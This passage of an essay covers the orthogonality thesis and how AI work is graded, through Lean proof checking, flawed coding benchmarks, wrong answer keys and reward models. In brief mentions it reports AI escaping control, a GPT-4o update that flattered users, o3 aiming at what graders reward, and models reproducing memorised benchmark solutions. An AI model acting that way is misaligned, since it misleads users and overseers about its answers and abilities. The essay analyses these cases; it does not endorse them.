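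Constitutivists also have to decide what being an agent requires. If it requires only choosing suitable means to one's ends, a paperclip maker meets the standard perfectly. If it requires valuing humanity, a paperclip maker fails the standard, but it may not be an agent in Korsgaard's sense. It would still be an agent in the ordinary, broader sense.

### Being wrong about one's own values

Expressivists, much like Hare, hold that calling a goal correct expresses approval or a plan to act and doesn't describe the goal. This explains the disagreement in Moral Twin Earth well, since one group approves of breaking the promise and the other disapproves, whatever properties regulate their words.

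Expressivists have a harder time explaining how a moral judgment can be mistaken, since they think it isn't meant to represent anything. *Fallibility without Facts* (Gamester 2022) uses the example of someone who thinks eating meat is wrong. She can easily call people who disagree mistaken, because that only expresses her own view again. But she should also be able to think that she might be wrong herself.

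Simon Blackburn explains what it means for someone to think she might be mistaken about eating meat. She admires certain qualities in a thinker, such as being well informed, imaginative, mature and coherent, and she knows that she could have more of them. For Blackburn, to think that she might be mistaken is to think that she might change her mind if she had more of these qualities.

Andy Egan objected that this makes her "unpardonably smug", borrowing Blackburn's own phrase. Suppose her view about meat would survive every improvement, and Bob's opposite view would survive every improvement of his. She can say that Bob's view is stable but mistaken, because she disagrees with it. But she can't make sense of her own view being stable but mistaken, so she seems immune to a kind of error that Bob can make.

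Gamester answers that when two reasonable outlooks disagree this fundamentally, it may be indeterminate which is correct. Neither she nor Bob would then be definitely mistaken, and the asymmetry would disappear. This is fairer to Bob, but if she admits that it's indeterminate whether eating meat is wrong, it's unclear how firmly she can go on condemning it.

### Reflecting on a goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine a common argument that AI could cause human extinction. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Its second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon think the first premise requires general intelligence, meaning human abilities on a greater scale, while the second is true only of instrumental intelligence, which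 is skill at reaching a given goal. If so, the premises use "intelligence" in two different senses, and together they don't support the conclusion.

People with general intelligence can ask whether a goal is worth having. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI expect such a program to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off. To realise this, it would have to think about much more than the board, and Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

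Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could certainly consider changing its goal, but would need a criterion to evaluate the idea. Suppose a paperclip maker considers preserving ecosystems instead. Its goal is still to make paperclips, so it will judge each option by how many paperclips it leads to, and will usually keep its goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The machine agrees only because doing so leads to more paperclips.

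Häggström adds that greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to hold false beliefs. If "killing all humans has negative utility" means that it would lead to fewer wins at Go, it may well be false, and a clever Go program won't believe it. If it means that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, the program can believe it without changing its goal.

Humans do revise their final goals, which seems to support Müller and Cannon. Häggström suggests that people may revise them because they don't clearly know what they want. He admits that his argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent agent can have a stable final goal. His reply still shows that the ability to reflect isn't enough for Müller and Cannon's argument, which also needs reflection to lead toward some particular goal.

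### Knowing what is right and caring about it

According to Häggström, a superintelligent machine would give up paperclips for moral reasons only if there were an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and discovering it made the agent act on it. The last condition is a strong kind of moral internalism, the view that moral judgments motivate the people who make them. *The domain of orthogonality* argues that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large share of the combinations of goal and intelligence that Bostrom allows. Bostrom replies that an agent might be superb at planning but lack another faculty it needs to understand such truths fully.

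Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* reports that in a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and about 41% toward internalism. If these views were independent, about 27% would hold both. The real share is probably lower, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

Dung argues that even strong internalism wouldn't rule out a machine that acts immorally. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers and give good ethical advice but have no inclination to follow it. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but deny that she is making a genuine moral judgment when she says "I ought to keep my promise". In the same way, if a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that the statement wasn't a sincere moral judgment.

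The philosopher Peter Railton offers a more empirical reason for hope. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as support. If so, a system might be unable to become generally intelligent without also becoming good at moral thinking. Dung replies that being good at moral thinking is still different from having moral goals. That is true, but Railton's hypothesis could matter for what developers are likely to build, if the easiest way to learn to think about ethics also produced some concern for it.

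Even a machine that discovered and adopted the correct goal might not be good for people. Häggström recalls that Bostrom considered the possibility that the correct goal is to maximise pleasure. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a machine with this goal would have reason to replace us with something more efficient. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the machine would leave humanity the Milky Way.

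### Goals that change as agents learn

Häggström credits Armstrong with a useful way of comparing these views. An agent's goal may change as the agent reflects, and the views differ on how many goals it could finally settle on. Under the orthogonality thesis, it could settle on almost any goal. If every intelligent agent would discover the correct goal and act on it, there is only one. The number could also be somewhere in between.

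Jessica Taylor, who proposed measuring an agent's intelligence before identifying its goals, argues that goals and intelligence are neither fully tied together nor fully independent. She calls this the "obliqueness thesis". An agent describes its goals using its concepts, and learning changes those concepts. Suppose a healer wants to strengthen her patients' vital force, then learns enough biology to realise that it doesn't exist. She can no longer pursue that goal. She might now aim for long life, comfort or physical strength, but she can't learn from biology which of these to choose.

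A defender of orthogonality could say that the healer always wanted her patients to be well, and was only wrong about what that involved. Her past behaviour may not settle this, for the same reason that Alice's orders don't show whether she wants pepperoni next year. Taylor's point seems right about humans, whose beliefs and values are hard to separate. It's a weaker objection to the claim that someone could build a machine that keeps them separate. Also, an agent that changes its goals as it learns doesn't necessarily move toward better ones.

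Several arguments from 2026 do give the change a direction. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April, argues that clever paperclip makers, though possible, probably wouldn't last. A paperclip maker would have to keep translating "paperclip" into new terms as its understanding of physics improved, and to resist changes that would make it more adaptable. A competitor that valued intelligence for its own sake would have neither burden. The essay therefore predicts that competition will favour minds that want more intelligence, but it doesn't predict that they will be kind.

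The translation might not take much effort, since a machine that can take over a planet can presumably keep track of what a paperclip is. The essay also admits that a machine with a simple goal might defeat its rivals before competition had time to favour anything else. One reader pointed out that ants are very successful without being clever. Most importantly, competition would show which goals spread, but it would take another argument to show that those goals are correct, as with survival in Algorithmic Common Intelligence.

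*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the separation of intelligence from values unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Goals do influence what an agent pays attention to, and therefore what it knows. But to refute the orthogonality thesis, we would need evidence that knowledge also influences goals, so that agents with different needs arrive at the same final goal as they learn more.

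*Against Coercion* (2026) compares moral truths with mathematical ones. Humans, machines and aliens should all accept a correct proof, so if moral truths are real in the same way, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will agree about them. But an agent can accept a truth without acting on it. In the pebble-sorters example, Biko's machine accepts every proof about prime numbers and still builds heaps of 91, which is not prime. *Against Coercion* adds the condition that the AI must be a genuine moral agent, but if being a moral agent already includes caring about moral truths, this condition assumes what the argument needed to show.

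Dung thinks that how developers train AI gives some support to the orthogonality thesis. With reinforcement learning, they can train a system to be excellent at maximising almost any reward, even a silly one. For example, some game-playing systems have learned to score points with great skill by moving in circles forever. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a trained system's goal can differ from what its training rewarded. Dung also leaves open whether developers could use any reward at all to train a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

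### Orthogonality and the definition of intelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis uses a definition of intelligence that doesn't mention correct goals. If we instead define intelligence as a tendency toward correct outcomes, and there is a correct final goal that determines which outcomes those are, the thesis is false by definition. A machine that fills the world with paperclips would reliably bring about incorrect outcomes, so it wouldn't be intelligent, however well it planned, and "a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser" would be a contradiction in terms.

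For example, Biko's machine attempts 1,000 heaps of 91 and completes 990. A clumsy apprentice attempts 1,000 heaps of 101, completes 300, and miscounts the other 700, none of which is prime. Measured by their own goals, the machine succeeds 99% of the time and the apprentice 30%. By the pebble-sorters' standard, which counts only prime heaps as correct, the machine scores zero and the apprentice still scores 30%, so the apprentice is more intelligent.

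Even this definition doesn't fully tie intelligence to correct goals, because it measures results. Suppose someone promises Biko's machine an extra heap of 91 for every thousand prime heaps it builds. The machine will now build almost only correct heaps and count as highly intelligent, although its final goal hasn't changed.

Arbital notes that philosophers have sometimes built the reasonableness of an agent's goals into the definition of intelligence, but that this doesn't change whether engineers can build a paperclip maximiser or how good it would be at acquiring metal. We would only need another word for what it is good at. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) avoids this problem by using two words from the start: "Wisdom governs optimization; intelligence performs it." A paperclip maximiser is then intelligent but not wise.

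The pebble-sorters don't make this distinction. They dismiss a mind that would build heaps of 8 by saying, "Any mind that stupid is too dumb to be a threat." They are right to call it stupid if "stupid" means that it builds incorrect heaps, but such a mind might still outwit them and take every pebble on the planet.

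## Proof checkers, tests and human graders as standards for AI systems

To train and compare models, AI developers need a procedure that separates right answers from wrong ones. They can grade a model's work this way without knowing whether any final goal is correct. The strictest procedure in common use is a program that checks mathematical proofs, and the loosest is asking someone which of two answers they prefer. Software tests and answer keys fall in between.

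### How Lean checks a proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that no human could digest that much code.

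Lean treats a statement as a type of data and a proof as a program that produces something of that type. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* calls this idea the Curry–Howard correspondence. For example, suppose a and b are even, meaning that a = r + r and b = s + s for some whole numbers r and s. To prove that a + b is even, the author has to supply a whole number k and show that a + b = k + k. The number r + s works because (r + r) + (s + s) = (r + s) + (r + s), and Lean checks each rearrangement against the rules of addition. If the author supplied r + s + 1 instead, the two sides would differ by 2, and Lean would reject the proof.

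A large part of Lean translates what the author writes into tiny logical steps, and a much smaller part, the kernel, checks them. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can see whether a company's accounts add up without understanding its business. The kernel has had bugs, so programmers have written separate versions of it in several languages, because such versions are unlikely to share a bug. Every version tried on the Riemann proof accepted it, and one took 28 minutes.

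Human referees can't give as much certainty about a very long proof as a computer proof checker can. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. After four years, a panel of twelve referees said they were 99% sure the proof was correct. Hales then set out to have a computer check it, and the check was finished in 2014.

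### Whether the theorem says what people meant

Lean guarantees only the theorem as it is written in Lean. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement that isn't the Riemann hypothesis, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it. The same thing can happen by mistake. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, sets 1/0 equal to 0 so that division always gives a number. In ordinary arithmetic, 1 and −1 are the only real numbers that equal their own reciprocals, but in Lean 0 does too. Someone who forgot this could prove a surprising theorem about reciprocals that held only because of 0, and Lean would accept the proof because it would be valid.

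This problem was unusually small for the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, and experts had checked it. Alpöge used that statement, so he couldn't have adjusted it to suit his proof.

Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered them in a joint statement, which the Chinese news site IT之家 reprinted in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026). They confirmed that the theorem was stated correctly, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly the theorem as stated, and that the proof was valid. For the third check, they put Mathlib's formal statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to compare it with Alpöge's theorem. Two of the programs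 they used for the fourth check come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that the programs can't accept a false proof.

Computers did most of this work, but people had to judge whether the statement was right. That statement fits on one line, though it depends on Mathlib's definitions. Other theorems will be harder to check this way. *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (The Stanford Daily, 2026) reports that Buzzard said existing libraries lack a great deal of mathematics. Someone has to write the missing definitions, and an AI system that writes them may get them wrong.

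### A proof that nobody has mastered

Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had objected to this kind of result. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao 2026), accepts that AI can solve major open problems but calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

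In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would spend years discussing and simplifying the ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists worry that AI companies are producing solutions faster than anyone can do this.

Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, is more optimistic about AI but agrees that there is more to mathematics than solving problems. He thinks that even if AI had solved every problem in the Langlands program, a large set of linked conjectures in number theory and related fields, it would be naive to say that it had "solved number theory", just as the periodic table didn't solve chemistry.

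It's much harder to check whether something increases understanding than whether it is a valid proof. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", which show how someone could have thought of an idea. Such an explanation may begin with a simple idea that is wrong and then repair it, which a proof can't do. Sanderson's test is whether the reader can see where each new idea comes from, and he admits there will never be a version of Lean that can check this. At the Stanford symposium, Terence Tao suggested that the measure should be whether someone can give a talk about the proof and take questions.

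Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that the classification of finite simple groups, which human mathematicians proved over decades, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to work through AI proofs in the same way. But he also says that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, so he disagrees with the medallists mainly about whether understanding will follow AI proofs.

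### Tests that reject working code

Programmers can use Lean to prove things about software too. In *Lean*, De Moura (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI translated a widely used compression library into Lean and proved that the code was correct for every possible input. Most programs have no such proof, and developers instead run them on a limited number of inputs and check the results.

SWE-bench Verified uses tests to judge code changes written by AI models. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and it soon became a standard measure of AI programming ability. Each of its 500 tasks is based on a real problem reported in an open-source project. The model sees the report and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests. Its change must pass tests of the fix and other tests that check for damage to the rest of the code.

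In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks, with tests that rejected working solutions:

| Problem | Share of the 138 tasks |
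|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of the code that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% |
| Tests check for extra features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

In one task, a model had to make a diagram tool read the "type hints" that programmers add to Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, because the person who originally fixed the problem had used that name. A model that fixed the problem but gave the function any other name failed.

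The share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59.4%, because OpenAI audited tasks that a good model had found difficult. But even if the other 362 tasks had no flaws, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A programmer who did exactly what the descriptions asked and never guessed the hidden requirements would score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left very little room for real improvement.

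Models could still score higher by using memorized answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added it. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and solution of one task from only its ID number.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed some broken ones, amounting to at least about 10% of all the tasks. Some tests were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*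 reports that some models had copied the solution from the project's history. The same benchmark can therefore include some tests that are too strict and others that are too lenient.

### Asking the maintainer

A code change can pass every test and still be so badly written that the maintainers who run the project wouldn't want it. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would accept, or "merge", them. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain and decided what "mergeable" meant for each, spending over 40 hours per task.

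FrontierCode's grading combines tests with a marking scheme. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that each requirement has a weight, that failing any "blocker" requirement reduces an attempt's mark to zero, and that the final mark is the average of five attempts. If a model's attempts would otherwise score 90, 90, 80, 90 and 95, but the last one fails a blocker, the final mark is 70 instead of 89. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026, and Anthropic reported the next month that its Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1%.

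FrontierCode's standard is closer to what a software project needs, but it depends more on particular people. Two maintainers may disagree about how much explanation a piece of code should include, and a change that suits one project may not suit another. Maintainers also make mistakes by their own standards. Many of the bugs in SWE-bench got into the software when a maintainer accepted the code that contained them.

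### Wrong answers in the key

Answer keys are simpler than tests because a grader only compares a model's answer with the stored one, but the stored answer may be wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, released in 2025, contains about 2,500 questions at the limit of expert knowledge. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted the key for about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The stored answer to a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, each of which lasted about a thousandth of a second, and in bulk it would probably be a solid rather than a gas.

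The exam's designers had kept questions that leading models were marked wrong on, which tends to select for wrong answer keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and a model gives the true answer to 90% of the questions in both groups. It will miss 95 of the 950 questions with correct keys. It will also be marked wrong on nearly all of the other 50, because true answers don't match their keys. An exam made up of the questions it was marked wrong on would have wrong keys for about 50 of 145 questions, or about a third.

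### Why guessing pays

A test with a perfect answer key can still encourage bad answers if its marking scheme is wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models state falsehoods confidently partly because most benchmarks give one mark for a right answer and none for anything else. "I don't know" then scores the same as a mistake, so a model does best by always guessing.

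Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing correctly. If a wrong answer scores zero, guessing earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 marks on average. If a wrong answer loses one mark, guessing averages 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 marks, so the model should admit that it doesn't know.

| Cost of a mistake | Average for a 20% guess | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0 |

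Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each correctly answers 60 out of 100 questions without guessing. On the remaining 40, the first model guesses and gets 8 right, while the second responds "I don't know." The first model wins by 68 to 60 if there is no penalty, but loses by 36 to 60 if one mark is deducted for each wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) marks for a mistake. The penalty is 1 mark for a threshold of 0.5 and 3 marks for 0.75. Guessing then improves the model's expected score only when its confidence is above the threshold. Unlike a proper scoring rule, this scheme doesn't require the model to state a probability, only to answer or say "I don't know".

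The scheme leaves open what the threshold should be. A reasonable threshold depends on what people will use the answers for, since a wrong answer about a drug dose might kill someone, while a wrong answer in a pub quiz does no harm. Stating the threshold in the question at least gives the model the standard that applies.

### Human and model judges

Many requests, such as "write a kind letter to my landlord", have no proof, test or answer key. Choi, who ties correctness to a domain, says that a conversational reply is correct relative to an evaluator's judgment. AI developers collect a large number of such judgments by showing people two answers and asking which they prefer. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a number r that predicts these choices. The usual formula is

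$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If one answer gets a 2 and the other gets a 1, the formula predicts that 73% of people will prefer the first. The developers then train the original model to produce answers that get high numbers. Sometimes they replace the human judges with an AI model, which is cheaper.

A preference shows which answer someone liked, and people can like an answer for bad reasons. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. That feedback may have accurately predicted which replies users would enjoy, but it was a poor guide to whether the replies helped them. A model can also learn to aim for what it predicts the grader will reward, as later versions of o3 tended to do.

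Even an honest judge can miss differences. *On the Definition of Intelligence* defines intelligence as the ability to produce new examples of a concept from given ones, and measures it by whether any judge in a chosen group can tell the new examples from the originals. Suppose judges score film frames for how much they look like the work of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Real frames average 0.90 and a model's frames average 0.87. If the permitted difference is 0.05, the model passes, because its frames differ by only 0.03.

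That result is meaningful only if the judges are precise enough. If their margin of error is 0.10, they can't establish that the difference is below 0.05. As models improve, the remaining differences may become too small for the judges to detect, and two models would then look equally good even if one was better.

Several judges together can do better than one. If three judges each pick the better answer 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will pick it about 90% of the time. But if they all tend to prefer longer answers, they will make the same mistakes, and a majority vote won't correct them. The same applies to AI judges with similar training.

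A judge can be less capable than the system it judges, because telling a good answer from a bad one is sometimes far easier than producing a good one. Lean's kernel could never find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it could check one, because the proof would come in steps small enough for it to test. Judging is hardest when nobody knows how to break it into smaller steps, as with the letter to the landlord.

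### Whether correctness lay elsewhere all along

When OpenAI reported that tests rejected correct solutions, the engineers had judged the solutions by whether they did what the description asked, not by whether they passed the tests. For example, a diagram tool that reads type hints does so whatever its functions are called. The tests were therefore only evidence of correctness, even before anyone noticed that they were unreliable.

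Replacing a standard doesn't always mean the old one was mistaken. Suppose a project's maintainers require programmers to indent code by four spaces, and later change the rule to two. They would now reject code that they accepted last year, but they wouldn't say that accepting it was an error. They would say so if they learned that the code had been deleting users' files. People's willingness to revise their old verdicts is a sign that they were using the standard to detect something other than compliance with it.

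It is an imperfect sign, because people can refuse to revise a wrong verdict. The examiners could have kept defending their answer key, but that would not have made oganesson a gas.

The goal is harder to identify in mathematics. For centuries, mathematicians gave their highest honours to people who proved theorems. This record fits both the goal of proving theorems and the goal of understanding mathematics, because the people who found the proofs nearly always understood them. Similarly, the designers of the video game agent could tell whether its goal was the coin or the right-hand end of the level only by moving the coin. With AI, people can now obtain proofs without understanding them.

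Sanderson cites an essay that Bill Thurston, another Fields Medallist, wrote three decades before large language models. Thurston thought the right question was how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. Sanderson uses the essay to answer the suspicion that mathematicians began to value understanding more highly when machines started to beat them at proofs. The essay is good evidence of what Thurston wanted, but weaker evidence about the profession, which by Sanderson's account has tended to treat explanation as second-class work. Mathematicians rarely had to choose between a proof and an understanding of it, so there may be no fact about which the profession as a whole would have chosen.
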